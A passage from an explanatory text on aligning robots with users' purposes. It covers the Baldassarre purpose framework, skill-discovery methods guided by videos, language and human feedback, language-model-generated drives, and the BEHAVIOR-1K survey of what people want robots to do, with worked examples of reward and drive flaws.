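Baldassarre and colleagues divide the problem of aligning an autonomous robot into four sub-problems. If the man has no pills at eight, a failure to solve any of the four could be the reason.

| Sub-problem | What the robot has to get right | How it could fail the man |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Its purposes match the person's | Its mission is to keep the table bare |
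| Arbitration | It chooses well between its purposes | It was charging its battery at eight |
| Grounding | It finds the goal that fits this domain | It took a tin of mints for the pillbox |
| Competence | It can reach the goal | It dropped the pillbox on the way |

They suggest three strategies for alignment. The designer can hardwire a need, which works only if the designer knows in advance what users will want. The user can state the purpose in language, which both the user and the robot can represent. They may share the sentence "pills within reach" but still disagree about how far the man can reach, and settling that could take a lot of feedback. Language models can do some of this work. *From Language to Drives* (Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro, 2026) uses them to turn a user's words into missions and drives.

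The third strategy is to learn the mission from examples. The user shows the robot several good outcomes, or the robot finds outcomes itself for the user to approve or reject. This takes up the user's time, and a few examples can fit many different purposes, just as one behaviour can fit many rewards. An assistance game would let the robot keep narrowing down the user's purpose as it watched them.

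### Choosing between purposes

A household robot always has several purposes, and sometimes it can't pursue them all at once. The simplest way to choose between them is to rank them in a fixed order, so that the robot satisfies the most important purpose before it considers the next. This suits safety rules, but a robot that ranked avoiding any possible spill first might never bring anyone soup.

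A more flexible method is to choose at random, with better odds for more important purposes:

Prob(i) = exp(β π_i U_i) / Σ_j exp(β π_j U_j)

Here π_i is the priority of purpose i (not a policy), U_i is its current utility, and β controls how strongly the robot favours the purpose with the highest product of priority and utility. Suppose visiting the man has priority 5, charging has priority 2, and both have a utility of 1. With β = 1, the robot chooses the visit about 95% of the time. With β = 0.2, it does so about 65% of the time.

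When purposes are compatible, the robot can instead combine them in one motivational space and add up their weighted utilities:

U_total = Σ_i π_i U_i(e_i),

where e_i is the robot's current position in the encoding space of purpose i. It can then look for a state that does well overall, such as one where it is charging beside the man's chair.

Baldassarre and colleagues advise designers to change priorities rather than utilities when one purpose should become more or less important. A utility function ranks the outcomes within a purpose, and changing it could alter that ranking. But both formulas use only the product of priority and utility, so doubling all of a purpose's utilities has the same effect as doubling its priority. The advice matters when someone changes some utilities more than others.

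*An Autonomous Drive Balancing Strategy for the Design of Purpose*, an earlier paper by Romero, Bellas and Duro, explores ways for a robot to set these priorities itself by balancing its drives. That could help when the robot has to weigh charging its battery against following its curiosity. It would be less suitable when the man and his daughter want different things, because the robot would then be choosing whose wishes to put first.

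### From a purpose to a skill

A mission such as "fruit sorted into different containers" doesn't specify any particular fruit. To ground it, the robot has to identify the objects around it, work out which ones the mission covers, and generate arrangements that would satisfy it. With two apples, two pears and two containers, it could put the apples in the first container and the pears in the second, or the other way round. If a tomato is also on the counter, the robot has to decide whether the user would count it as fruit, so an alignment problem can arise again at this stage.

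The robot then has to learn to reach the goal. It can use the goal to compute its reward, which is 1 if its observation belongs to the goal and 0 otherwise. If the mission or the grounding contains errors, the reward will too, and the robot will learn them.

Taken literally, this reward conflicts with the definition of a purpose, which includes every point whose utility isn't zero. The points in the purpose "Don't visit at night" have negative utility, so the resulting goal is the set of night-time visits, and the robot would receive a reward of 1 for each of them. The 2024 version of the paper avoids this in its main example, where the robot stores a state as a goal only if its utility is above zero. A designer using the 2025 formulas would need to add the same condition.

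### One good outcome or all of them

Some users need only one good outcome. The man doesn't care which of his 10 places the pillbox is in. Others want the robot to master every outcome of some kind, because they'll choose between them later. Someone might want a robot to learn everything it can about handling fruit and vegetables, so that it is ready for whatever recipe comes up. Baldassarre and colleagues call the first kind of purpose extrinsic and the second intrinsic. With P for the states that satisfy the person's purpose, R(s) for the robot's competence at reaching state s and th for a minimum level, the two users are satisfied when

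one outcome: there is some s in P with R(s) > th

every outcome: R(s) > th for all s in P.

To train a robot for the first user, designers would maximise its competence at whichever outcome it does best. For the second, they would maximise its average competence over all the outcomes. Three invented robots with ten possible outcomes show the difference:

| Robot's competence | Best outcome | Average |
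|---|---|---|
| 0.99 at one outcome, 0 at the other nine | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 at all ten | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 at nine outcomes, 0 at the tenth | 0.99 | 0.89 |

With a minimum of 0.75, all three robots satisfy the user who needs one outcome, but only the second robot satisfies the user who needs all ten. The third robot has a higher average, so training for the average would favour it. Baldassarre and colleagues allow for this by saying that the user who needs all ten may settle for as many as possible. That is reasonable for recipes, but less so if the tenth outcome is the one the user will need in an emergency.

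The conditions for satisfying the user refer to the user's purpose, but the training formulas refer to the robot's own goal. The two are equivalent only if the robot is already aligned. In the pillbox example, a robot trained for one outcome could get a perfect score by learning to put the box on the radiator. A robot trained for every outcome would learn to put the box in all 12 places on its list, including four the man rejects, but would never practise the two places missing from the list.

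### Visiting by day and by night

The paper's main example follows a user who keeps adjusting a robot's purposes after seeing what it does. The robot lives with a person and a battery charger, and has a built-in need for energy. The user gives it the mission of being near the person during the day, when the person smiles at it.

At first, the mission has a much higher priority than the need. In two daytime trials the robot visits the person and neglects its battery, which could run flat. At night the mission has no effect, so only the battery matters. The robot goes to the charger, but in one trial it passes the sleeping person on the way and disturbs them, which nothing in its purposes discourages.

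The user then sets the mission's priority to 5, compared with 2 for the battery, and gives visiting at night a negative utility. In four more trials, the robot visits the person by day, recharging when it has to, and at night it stays away from the person and charges.

Baldassarre and colleagues imagined these trials to explain the framework and did not simulate them. The numbers don't quite produce the improved behaviour. If both utilities have a maximum of 1, a visit is worth up to 5 and charging only up to 2, so a robot that compared the two would still choose the visit when its battery was empty. To produce the improved behaviour, the utility of charging would have to rise above 2.5 when the battery was low, or the robot would have to plan ahead and recognise that a flat battery would prevent later visits.

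The 2024 version of the scenario has more steps, and each purpose the user adds leaves something out. The first is "visit the human during the day", worth 1 point. It doesn't discourage visits at night, so in two trials the robot visits at night and neither gains nor loses points. The user next adds "recharge at night", hoping that the robot will have a full battery by day. This purpose doesn't discourage recharging by day, and the paper suggests that the user might later have to forbid that. Finally, the user adds "do not visit at night", with a penalty of 10 points. A robot that visits the person and recharges on the same night now loses 10 points for the visit and gains 1 for recharging, for a total of −9.

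The last rule also has a gap. If the person fell at three in the morning and called for help, the robot would lose 10 points for going to them. The user could add an exception for calls for help, and perhaps another for falls that leave the person unable to call. A user who found the robot beside their bed would know at once what to forbid, but they might not notice a missing exception until an emergency happened.

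The user is also limited to rules about things the robot can represent. Every purpose in the scenario depends on the robot knowing whether it is day or night. A rule about sleep would be closer to what the user means, since it would also cover afternoon naps, but the robot would have to recognise when someone is asleep. The smile is only a convenient sign that the visit is welcome, so a robot that looked for smiles might spend its time with a cheerful visitor and neglect a resident who felt low and would have benefited from company.

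### What the framework assumes

The framework's most useful distinction is between purposes and goals. If the man moved in with his daughter, his robot would need new goals but could keep the same purpose. A robot that had learned only the goal "pillbox on the kitchen table" might keep carrying his pills to the kitchen while he ate in the living room. Dividing the problem into sub-problems is also practical, because each needs a different fix.

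The framework assumes that a set of observations can express what a person wants. Like other end-state tests, it therefore ignores how the robot reached a state, unless each observation includes a record of earlier events.

The assumption that the user has a definite purpose is harder to relax. In the formulas, P_h exists before the robot starts to learn, and the robot's job is to match it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column* objects that people often don't know what they want. The visiting scenario seems to support this, since the user may have had no opinion about night-time visits until the robot made one. If so, the user had no complete purpose for the robot's first mission to match. The framework lets users revise their purposes, but its definition of alignment can't show whether a revision corrects the robot's mistake or reflects a change of mind.

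Baldassarre and colleagues also do not prove that a robot could become aligned. Their framework defines a mission using the person's true purpose and a correct alignment function, and a robot has neither. They write from the viewpoint of an outside observer who can see both, and they describe their proposals for the four sub-problems as strategies towards solutions. These strategies have to be tested in experiments, and some experiments have begun with systems such as the one in *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning* (Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre, 2025).

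Two of the framework's developers, Duro and Santucci, have since argued with van Lier and colleagues that full alignment with human values is impossible. Someone has to choose the values, the chosen values may conflict or leave too much open to interpretation, people's values change, and engineers may be unable to build all of this into a machine. The argument is strong for a whole society's values, but it applies less clearly to a small purpose in one home, where the man's list of places for his pillbox could well match the robot's.

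Van Lier and colleagues therefore ask when misalignment is acceptable. They answer that the remaining risk must be limited, that someone must be able to justify it to the people who bear it, and that the assessment must stay open to revision. Whether an error is tolerable may depend more on how easily it can be put right than on how often it happens. By this standard, a robot that sometimes leaves the pillbox on the floor could be acceptable, while one that very occasionally leaves it within a child's reach might not be, because the harm could be permanent.

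They also think people partly have to discover what makes a robot useful, because what people expect to need may not help much in practice. They would first place learning robots in organisations such as hospitals and museums, where staff can watch them and phase out unwanted behaviour. The remaining behaviours would set the limits on what a robot may learn in a private home. The plan is untested, and they leave open who would oversee it. Limits that suit an institution may also be wrong for a home. A care home might forbid robots to leave medicine on a table, where another resident could take it, and a robot following the same rule in the man's kitchen would put his pills in the cupboard.

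## Robots that learn skills under a user's purpose

Experiments with the purpose framework build on older research called unsupervised skill discovery, in which a robot has no task and earns rewards for varied behaviour. Many of the resulting skills are useless or unsafe, so researchers have added human guidance through comparisons, labels, videos and written instructions. Two systems by developers of the purpose framework start from a purpose stated in the user's own words. One uses it to choose which objects the robot practises with, and the other turns it into drives.

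### Varied skills without a task

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced a method called DIAYN. At the start of each practice run, the software picks a skill number z at random, and the robot acts on that number until the run ends. A second network, the discriminator, receives each state the robot reaches and guesses which skill it is using. The robot's reward at each step is

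r = log q(z | s) − log p(z),

where q(z | s) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct skill in state s, and p(z) is the probability of picking that skill at the start.

With eight equally likely skills, p(z) is 1/8. If the discriminator assigns all eight the same probability, q is also 1/8 and the reward is 0. If it assigns the correct skill a probability of 0.9, the reward is ln(0.9 × 8) ≈ 1.97, close to the maximum of ln 8 ≈ 2.08. The robot therefore gets a higher reward by making its skills easier to tell apart.

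A simulated two-legged "cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A one-legged hopper learned to hop, balance and dive. A four-legged "ant" learned to walk along many kinds of curve but never in a straight line. In some standard tests, one of the skills happened to solve the task, although the robot had never received the task's reward. Someone still had to score every skill on the task to find the one that solved it.

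Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that a slight difference between states is enough to distinguish two skills. They therefore train each skill to act as randomly as it can while staying recognisable, which should make the skills differ more. Rho, Li and colleagues (2024) write in *Language Guided Skill Discovery* that the skills often still differ only minutely. The discriminator is a neural network, which can detect very small numerical differences, and once it can identify every skill, the robot gains nothing by making them more different. The man's robot could hold its arm over the table at eight slightly different angles and earn nearly the full reward without moving a plate.

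Several newer methods reward the robot for covering distance. They learn a map φ that places each state at a point, and z becomes a direction on that map. The reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z, with ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ d(s, s′).

If a step moves the robot by (0.6, 0.8) on the map, it earns 0.6 when z is (1, 0) and 0.8 when z is (0, 1). The distance d limits how far one step can move the robot on the map. The LSD method sets d to the ordinary distance between states, and the METRA method sets it to the number of time steps needed to get from one state to the other.

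These methods produce larger movements, which aren't always better. In the tests in *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2025), a simulated cheetah trained with METRA flipped over in more than 70% of episodes. Rolling moves it across the ground, which is all the reward requires, but could damage a real robot.

The skills a robot learns depend on how variety is measured, and no measure is neutral. Lintunen trained simulated agents with three measures of how similar two skills are. With one, the skills moved away from the centre at different angles, with another they pushed away from each other, and with the third they differed in how widely they spread out. Lintunen also points out that researchers often use what they know about later tasks to decide how many skills to train and which features of the state to count. So even "unsupervised" methods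 may contain some of a designer's goals.

### Guidance from videos and language

In *Do's and Don'ts*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) guided METRA with eight short videos, four showing behaviour they wanted and four showing behaviour they didn't. They trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart, then multiplied METRA's reward by the classifier's output. If a movement looks unwanted and the classifier gives it 0.1, the robot gets only 10% of the usual reward for it.

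A simulated four-legged robot trained with videos of running as the good examples learned to run upright in every direction, though the videos showed only a few. When trained with METRA alone, it mostly rolled. Training that encouraged the good behaviour without using the unwanted examples took much longer to produce it.

Kim and colleagues also compared the videos with rewards written by hand. A simple rule that gave 1 point for the safe side of an area and 0 for the other worked better than the videos at keeping a robot on the safe side. For running without flipping, they subtracted a flipping penalty from a running reward. This worked poorly for the cheetah, because its body sometimes triggered the penalty as it ran. Videos may therefore be most useful when people can recognise what they want but can't easily write a rule for it. However, the videos came from the same simulated environments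 in which the robots trained, and a household would rarely have such recordings of its own robot.

Yang and colleagues replaced the videos with written descriptions. When the robot's software had exact measurements of its body, they asked ChatGPT or Claude to write a test. For the cheetah, the program counted the robot as flipped if its front tip was angled more than 90 degrees from level. When the robot had only camera images, they used CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches text. An image scored 1 if it was closer to "stands normally" than to "flips over", and 0 otherwise. They then multiplied METRA's reward by the score.

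In the camera version, their cheetah flipped less often than it did with any other method that also learned to move around. With the video method, it flipped in more than 35% of episodes. That method's classifier had learned to use the colour of the floor, which varied so that the robot could tell where it was, and it gave high scores to flipped postures it hadn't seen before. Like the robot models that ignored their instructions, it had substituted a feature of the scene for what people wanted. Kim and colleagues had avoided this problem in their own experiments by showing the classifier a plain floor and giving the robot's controller exact measurements.

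A strict score can also keep a robot from learning much. When Yang and colleagues gave a four-legged robot no reward for flipped states, it flipped less than 20% of the time but hardly left its starting point. When they let it keep 10% of the reward in those states, it stopped flipping altogether and explored much more. Presumably, it had to pass through some bad postures to learn good ones. Following two instructions at once was harder, and a robot cheetah told not to flip and to stay out of the area on the right obeyed only the first.

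Rho and colleagues used language to define the distance d itself. For each state, software writes the robot's measurements as a sentence, and a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, turns it into a description that follows the user's prompt. The distance between two states depends on how different their descriptions are:

d = 1 − cosine similarity of the two descriptions.

Cosine similarity compares the lists of numbers that a language network assigns to two texts. It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, so identical descriptions have a distance of 0.

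In one experiment, a robot arm started far from a cube. The prompt limited the language model's descriptions to the gap between the arm and the cube until the cube moved, and then to how far the cube had travelled. Waving the arm didn't change the description, so the robot got no reward for it. The learned skills moved the cube an average of 0.5 m, five times as far as the next best method. DIAYN and a similar method couldn't move it.

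In this comparison, Rho and colleagues told their robot that the cube mattered, but gave the other methods all the measurements with no hint about which to use. The result therefore shows the value of telling a robot what matters, but it may be weaker evidence for using language to do so. Skills that move an object farther also aren't necessarily more useful. A robot that had learned to push the man's glass half a metre in any direction could easily push it off the table.

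### Guidance from comparisons and labels

People can also guide the robot while it is learning. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, show a person two clips of the robot's behaviour and ask which is better. A network learns a reward from the answers, and the robot's total reward is

r = α × r_preference + r_variety.

A higher α brings the skills closer to what the person prefers but makes them less varied. A negative α would produce skills that the person dislikes. Since users may want different balances, one version of the method trains the robot for many values of α at once and lets the user choose one later.

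In one test, an agent learned to move around a simulated room with four hazardous areas. A second controller then used the agent's skills to reach random goals, without being told where the hazards were. The table shows the share of goals reached and the average penalty for entering hazardous areas.

| Method | Guidance during skill learning | Goals reached | Hazard cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN | None | 23.9% | 23.9 |
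| LSD | None | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| SMERL with preferences | Preferences first, then variety | 68.9% | 3.9 |
| Human-aligned skill discovery | Preferences and variety together | 98.5% | 6.7 |

The combined method nearly halved LSD's hazard cost and reached almost as many goals, but it still entered hazardous areas. The SMERL version was safer but missed almost a third of the goals. A user for whom entering a hazard is much worse than missing a goal might prefer the SMERL version.

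Comparing clips becomes inefficient when a robot has to learn many kinds of behaviour. If a user wants it to learn carrying, wiping and sorting, comparing two clips of wiping can't help it learn to sort. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, therefore ask people to label single clips with a kind of behaviour, such as "running", or as "irrelevant". They prove that the chance of a comparison being informative about a relevant kind of behaviour falls roughly in proportion to 1/n as the number of kinds n grows, while the chance of a label being informative doesn't depend on n. In a simulated room with up to 16 target areas, robots trained with comparisons began to miss areas when there were four, while those trained with labels covered the areas much more evenly.

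The main experiments used 1,400 labels. With only 40, the skills were worse, but they still did better on later tasks than skills from a method without human input. The software also has to choose its clips carefully. When it picked them at random, only 2% of the labelled hopper clips showed relevant behaviour.

Simulated people gave most of the feedback in both studies. In a small test of the labelling method, the researchers themselves gave 400 labels in about 20 minutes, and the robot learned similar skills. But their labels disagreed with the simulated ones 30% of the time, partly because the simulated person followed a hand-written reward that didn't always match human judgement. Members of a household might disagree with such a reward more often, and they might also disagree with each other.

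If the man watched clips of his robot, he would also have to label both a pointless wave of its arm and a glass falling on the floor "irrelevant". The reward discourages both, but it can't reflect that the falling glass is much worse.

### POEL: practising with the right objects

Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025), in *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, let a user guide a learning robot with one spoken sentence, such as "Learn to manipulate blue objects". Their system is called POEL, for purpose-directed open-ended learning. It works as follows:

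1. Speech recognition turns the user's words into text.
2. An object detector lists the objects in the scene and their positions.
3. A language model chooses the objects on the list that are relevant to the purpose.
4. The robot's arm starts each practice run near one of those objects.
5. The robot earns rewards for new experiences and for interacting with the chosen objects.

The reward has three equally weighted parts. The first is novelty, which POEL takes from an earlier system called LEXA. Several networks predict what will happen after an action, and the reward is higher when their predictions differ, because this suggests that the robot has little experience of such situations. The second part is 1 if the robot's gripper is less than 15 cm from a chosen object, and the third is 1 if the robot has raised the object by at least 5 cm; otherwise each is 0.

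Suppose the novelty reward is 0.3 everywhere. The robot then earns 0.3 for moving around far from the blue cube, 1.3 for moving close to it and 2.3 for lifting it. The novelty reward fades as the robot gains experience, but the other two rewards don't, so the robot keeps returning to the cube.

LEXA trains a separate policy to reproduce situations from the robot's stored camera images, so these rewards teach the robot to put the cube in a box only indirectly. If the robot spends more time handling the blue cube, it stores more images of the cube in different places, and this policy gets more practice at moving the cube to those places. A user can then give the robot a goal as an image.

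Cartoni and colleagues tested POEL in simulation, with a robot arm on a table surrounded by a red, a green and a blue cube and two boxes. They trained robots with either the blue or the green cube as the purpose. The red cube was always a distraction. Each robot then attempted 24 goals:

| Type of goal | Number | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Taking up a posture | 6 | Joints close to the target positions |
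| Reaching the green or blue cube | 2 | Reaching the right cube |
| Pushing the green or blue cube | 8 | Cube within 15 cm of the target |
| Picking up and placing the green or blue cube | 8 | Cube in the correct box |

For a robot whose purpose concerned blue objects, nine of the goals involved the blue cube, nine involved the green one, and six involved neither.

The researchers compared POEL with LEXA and with ALAN*, their own reconstruction of a system whose code wasn't available. ALAN* also starts the arm near objects and rewards the robot for changing its surroundings, but it isn't given the user's purpose. POEL did much better than both on goals that involved the chosen cube. It learned to pick up that cube and place it in a box, which the other systems had not begun to learn. It did somewhat worse on goals that involved the other cube and about as well on postures.

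That is a reasonable tradeoff for a user who will only ask about blue objects. If the man said "learn to handle dishes" and later wanted help with his newspaper, he might have been better off with an unfocused robot. The size of the tradeoff is uncertain because the researchers trained only three robots per condition, or nine for LEXA. They also didn't test the starting position and the two rewards separately, so the gain could have come mostly from one of them.

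The experiment was easy for the language model because the purposes named the colours of the cubes. A purpose like "Learn to help me with breakfast" would require the model to decide whether the pillbox belongs with the bowl and the spoon. If it chose wrongly, the robot would practise with the wrong objects, and no later step would correct the mistake.

A list of relevant objects also can't show whether the user wants the robot to handle them. Suppose the man says, "Learn to clear the table without touching my pills." The pillbox is relevant to that purpose, but if the language model put it on the list, the robot would start near the pillbox and earn rewards for approaching it and picking it up. The purpose framework's formulas allow negative utilities for such cases, but POEL's rewards are never negative. A designer could add a second list of objects to avoid, with penalties for approaching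 them.

### From words to drives

A drive gives the robot more detailed guidance than a list of objects, because it measures how far a purpose is from being satisfied. Designers used to write drives by hand. Romero and colleagues gave a real two-armed robot three drives while it assembled parts: one for finished parts in the storage area, one for a supervisor's gesture of approval and one for energy. They measured energy with a light sensor because the robot relied on its cameras. All three drives began with a weight of 0.5, and the software tried new weights every 500 time steps. Halfway through, the researchers also required the robot to show each part to the supervisor, and the software adapted the weights to the new task. The exact weights didn't matter as long as they were in the right order.

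The newer system by Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues writes the drives itself, using three language models in sequence. The user states a purpose in speech or text and can add a picture of the result they want.

1. **Clarification.** A language model restates the purpose and asks about anything unclear. The user decides when it has understood.
2. **Missions.** Another model divides the purpose into end states, such as "red apple on the right side", and gives each one a weight for its importance.
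3. **Drives.** A third model writes a formula for each mission. The formula should be zero only when the mission is complete, and should increase smoothly as the robot gets further from completing it.

If the robot can't achieve the purpose because of its body or sensors, the models should report that, which is more informative than SayCan's ambiguous "done". The robot also has a built-in need to understand the user's purpose, which gives it a reason to keep asking until the purpose is clear.

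### Testing the dialogue

Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues chose three purposes: arranging apples by colour, sorting cylinders into baskets by colour, and stacking cylinders from largest to smallest in the middle of a table. For each purpose they wrote 15 vague requests of the kind a non-expert might make, such as "Place the apples where they belong". They ran all 45 requests under four conditions, with or without a picture and with or without dialogue.

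They then compared each final description with a detailed reference text they had written, again using cosine similarity. The original requests scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Without dialogue, a picture significantly improved the scores for the apples and the sorting task. With dialogue, scores were high for all three purposes with or without a picture, and the picture mainly saved time. People needed an average of 3 rounds of dialogue with a picture and 4.5 without one, and some conversations without a picture took up to 11.

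High similarity shows that the dialogue recovered much of what was in the reference text. This is useful evidence because the references contained details that a system could not have guessed from the instruction. In the sorting task, for example, the red cylinder belonged in the green basket and the blue one in the yellow basket. A system given only the instruction "Sort the cylinders on the table" would have had to ask or look at the picture to find this out.

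The score can't show whether any remaining difference matters. Consider these two descriptions:

- "Put the red apple on the right and the green apple on the left."
- "Put the green apple on the right and the red apple on the left."

Two descriptions that differ only in having the apples swapped contain the same words, so a measure that only counted words would give them a similarity of 1. The network in the study also uses word order, but it doesn't account for the fact that swapping the apples ruins the task while rewording the rest would be harmless. A description can also lose points for differing from the reference even when it is equally good. In the reference for the apples, the robot moves the red apple first, but the opposite order would be just as good for someone who only cares where the apples end up.

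The reference texts came from the researchers, so similarity to them isn't the same as alignment with a user. To measure alignment, the researchers could have shown people the robot's final arrangement, or several possible ones, and asked which they would accept.

### From missions to valid drives

An expert checked whether the missions and drives would lead the robot to fulfil each purpose. Descriptions that had gone through dialogue led to valid missions more often than those that hadn't, so the researchers used only these to test the drives. The drives for sorting cylinders were very good. For stacking, 6 of the 15 results were invalid, even though the stacking descriptions had also scored high for similarity to the reference. A description can score high and still leave out something the robot needs.

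Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues blame the failures mainly on ambiguity left over from the dialogue. The system wrote essentially the same drives on every run when a purpose was clear, but the drives often changed between runs when it was ambiguous. They suggest that the robot could treat such changes as a sign to ask another question. That could catch ambiguous purposes before the robot moved, but not a drive that was wrong in the same way every time.

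### A drive for the red apple

The drives for arranging the apples show how such an error could arise. The system produced four missions from the reference text. In the formulas, x and y are positions on the table, "gripper" is 1 when the robot is holding something and 0 otherwise, and "abs" means absolute value.

| Mission | Drive | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Red apple in hand | abs(gripper − 1) + abs(x_robot − x_red) + abs(y_robot − y_red) | 0.2 |
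| Red apple on the right side | max(0, 0.5 − x_red) | 0.4 |
| Green apple in hand | abs(gripper − 1) + abs(x_robot − x_green) + abs(y_robot − y_green) | 0.6 |
| Green apple on the left side | max(0, x_green − 0.5) | 0.8 |

The drive for "red apple on the right side" is max(0, 0.5 − x), where x is the position of the red apple. The middle of the table is at 0.5, and the expression "max" takes the larger of the two numbers. Suppose that the right edge of the table is at 1.0:

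| Where the red apple is | x | Calculation | Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the left half of the table | 0.3 | max(0, 0.2) | 0.2 |
| On the right half of the table | 0.8 | max(0, −0.3) | 0 |
| In the gripper, above the right half | 0.8 | max(0, −0.3) | 0 |
| On the floor, beyond the right edge | 1.2 | max(0, −0.7) | 0 |

When the apple is at 0.3, the drive is above zero, so the robot has a reason to move the apple to the right. At 0.8 the drive is correctly zero. But it is also zero when the apple has rolled off the right edge onto the floor, because the formula sets only a left limit and ignores height.

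A designer could repair the drive by adding a penalty for positions beyond the edge and another for the apple's distance above or below the surface of the table:

max(0, 0.5 − x) + max(0, x − 1.0) + abs(z − z_table),

where z is the apple's height when it rests on something and z_table is its height when it rests on the table. If the apple is on the floor 0.7 m below, at x = 1.2, the drive is now 0 + 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9. This only works if the robot can still locate the apple. If its camera loses sight of the apple and the software keeps the last known position, perhaps 0.95, the drive will still be zero.

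The four drives can also conflict. Suppose the red apple is in place at x = 0.8, and the robot is holding the green apple in its place at x = 0.2, with all the y positions equal. Both "side" drives are zero, and so is "green apple in hand". The only drive above zero is "red apple in hand", at 0.6, which contributes 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 to the weighted total. If the robot lets go of the green apple, "red apple in hand" rises to 1.6 and "green apple in hand" rises to 1. The total becomes

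0.2 × 1.6 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.92.

A robot that tried to minimize the weighted total would therefore never let go of the green apple. This needn't happen if the robot completes the missions in the order that the increasing weights are meant to reflect, and then stops considering them. But a drive that looks right by itself may still cause trouble when the robot combines it with others.

The same faults could affect the man's pills. The mission of keeping the pillbox within 70 cm of his chair might become the drive max(0, distance − 0.7), which is also zero when the pillbox is on the nearby floor or radiator. An engineer can read the formula and find this gap before the robot moves. Most users couldn't, but they could look at pictures of several arrangements where the drive is zero and reject the bad ones.

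### The test on a robot

Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues also connected their system to a robot's motivational software, in simulation and on a physical robot. The robot's purpose was to put a red cylinder in a box, and to press a green button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. The system wrote the missions and drives, and the robot used them as rewards to learn what to do.

The experiment consisted of ten runs of 50 trials each. The robot consistently reached the goal in three or four steps, close to the fewest possible from where the objects started, and needed fewer steps than a robot that explored by novelty alone. The drives clearly helped it learn this task. But any reasonable reward for the right outcome would probably beat novelty, so a comparison with drives written by an engineer would have been a harder test. The task, which involved one cylinder, one box and one button, was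 also simpler than the stacking task that had caused most of the invalid drives.

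## Finding out what people need from robots

Before a user can give a robot a purpose, designers have already decided which skills it starts with and whether it has arms for lifting a person or only wheels and a brush. They may simply have built what was feasible or what a funder would pay for. To find out what people want, designers can run surveys, watch people at work, design the robot together with its future users, or leave a robot with people for a long time.

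| Method | What designers can learn | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Which chores many people would like to hand over | Needs that few people have, and reactions to a real robot |
| Observation | What people do, including things they wouldn't think to mention | Whether they want a robot to do it |
| Participatory design | What users would change while change is still cheap | The views of people who can't take part |
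| Long trial | Whether people keep using the robot once it is no longer new | Needs the robot wasn't built for |

Researchers can also observe people's work without visiting them. To list the skills a construction robot would need, Sakib and colleagues started from US employment statistics and a government database of occupations. They chose seven occupations with many workers and found 169 task descriptions, 137 of which involved physical movement. They selected 30 instructional YouTube videos, which covered 59 of the physical tasks. They labelled 643 basic actions in these videos, 278 of which were moving or positioning something with the arm.

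The count gives designers a reason to make construction robots good at positioning things, but it leaves out the other 78 physical tasks, which had no video. It also doesn't show which actions workers would gladly give up, and a carpenter might enjoy the most common one.

### The survey behind BEHAVIOR-1K

In *BEHAVIOR-1K*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object that roboticists usually guess what people need. They collected 2,090 everyday activities from surveys of how people spend their days and from WikiHow instructions. They then asked 1,461 people in the United States, recruited online through Amazon Mechanical Turk, to rate on a ten-point scale how much they wanted a robot to do these activities for them. Each activity received 50 ratings.

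People most wanted robots to do tedious work, such as scrubbing the bathroom floor, washing floors and cleaning the bathtub. They least wanted robots to do recreational activities, such as playing games. Li and colleagues built a benchmark from the 909 highest-scoring activities and 91 from an earlier benchmark, whose activities researchers had picked themselves.

The ranking is more reliable at its ends than in the middle. Li and colleagues report a Gini index of 0.158 for the scores, where 0 would mean that every activity scored the same. Two activities chosen at random therefore differ by an average of 2 × 0.158 ≈ 32% of the mean score, or about 1.7 points if the mean were 5.5. If the ratings of one activity had a standard deviation of 3 points, the average of 50 ratings would have a standard error of 3/√50 ≈ 0.4. With a different set of raters, floor scrubbing and game-playing would still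 be far apart, but many activities near the cut-off could have changed places.

An average also hides needs that are strong but rare. Suppose two of the 50 people rating "getting dressed" can't dress themselves and give it a 10, while the other 48 give it a 2. Its average is (20 + 96) / 50 = 2.32. If all 50 give "cleaning the windows" a 6, it ranks far higher, although nobody depends on it. An online sample of the general population probably includes few people who need help with dressing, so their needs may barely affect the ranking. A designer who wanted to serve them would have to survey them separately.

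Li and colleagues also limited the benchmark to activities that don't require interaction with people, because realistic simulated humans are so hard to build. It can include washing a floor but not washing a person. A team that chose its skills from this list would leave out most personal care, however much people wanted it.

### From an activity to a goal condition

"Cook dinner" is too vague for a computer to check. Li and colleagues asked people without technical training to define each activity in a formal language called BDDL, which describes objects and their states at the start and at the end. For a simple dinner, the goal might be

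Cooked(fish) ∧ OnTop(fish, plate).

The simulator checks "Cooked" using the fish's temperature, and "OnTop" using the positions of the fish and the plate. Any arrangement that makes both true succeeds, so the cook can choose the pan and the plate. These conditions are closer to how people think about dinner than a list of coordinates would be.

The goal above still leaves out a good deal, such as whether the fish is warm when someone sits down to eat, whether there is enough of it, and whether anyone in the house likes fish. The person who rated "cook dinner" highly may have wanted a free evening, which a robot that needed constant supervision wouldn't provide. Five annotators with machine-learning experience checked a sample of the definitions and the other data and approved more than 96.8%. That is good evidence that the data make sense, but the annotators didn't ask the survey's respondents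 whether they would accept the results.

Researchers can separately measure some of what the goal conditions leave out. In their experiments, Li and colleagues recorded how far a robot moved objects around while it collected rubbish. One version displaced objects by a total of 12.3 m per run, and a version with a memory of earlier observations by 10.8 m. A third version displaced nothing because it never picked anything up, so disturbance has to be considered together with success. Stanford's *2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge* (2026), the annual competition built on the benchmark, ranks teams only by how well they meet the goal conditions.

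### Results on the benchmark

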